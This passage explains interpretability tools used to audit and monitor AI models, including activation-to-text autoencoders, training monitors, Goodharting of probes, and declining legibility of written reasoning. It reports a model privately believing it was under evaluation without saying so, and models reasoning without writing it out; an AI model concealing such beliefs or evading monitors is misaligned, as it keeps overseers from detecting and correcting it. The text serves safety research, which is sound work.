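The company used a newer tool in its pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

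That audit can show what the model represented shortly before release, but not when the representation formed. To find out, the researchers would have to examine earlier snapshots. This could take a lot of compute, because both parts of the tool start as copies of the model under study and are then trained with reinforcement learning. If every snapshot needed its own trained pair, the method would suit a few full audits much better than frequent checks.

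Developers also monitor the training process itself. The section on this in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers training environments, training data and tests of the monitoring used in reinforcement learning. The update also discusses "Goodharting", where a measure becomes less informative because people or training optimise for it. Frequent audits carry the same risk, because a developer who keeps adjusting a run until the probes find nothing may end up with a model whose problems those probes cannot detect. Keeping some probes and test prompts out of all decisions until the final audit would reduce this risk.

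Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants such tools during training as well as before release. The company increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, and it is concerned that models' written reasoning will reveal less over time. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

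Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, that is a reason to investigate internal warnings further, but still run behavioural tests when the internal results are clean.
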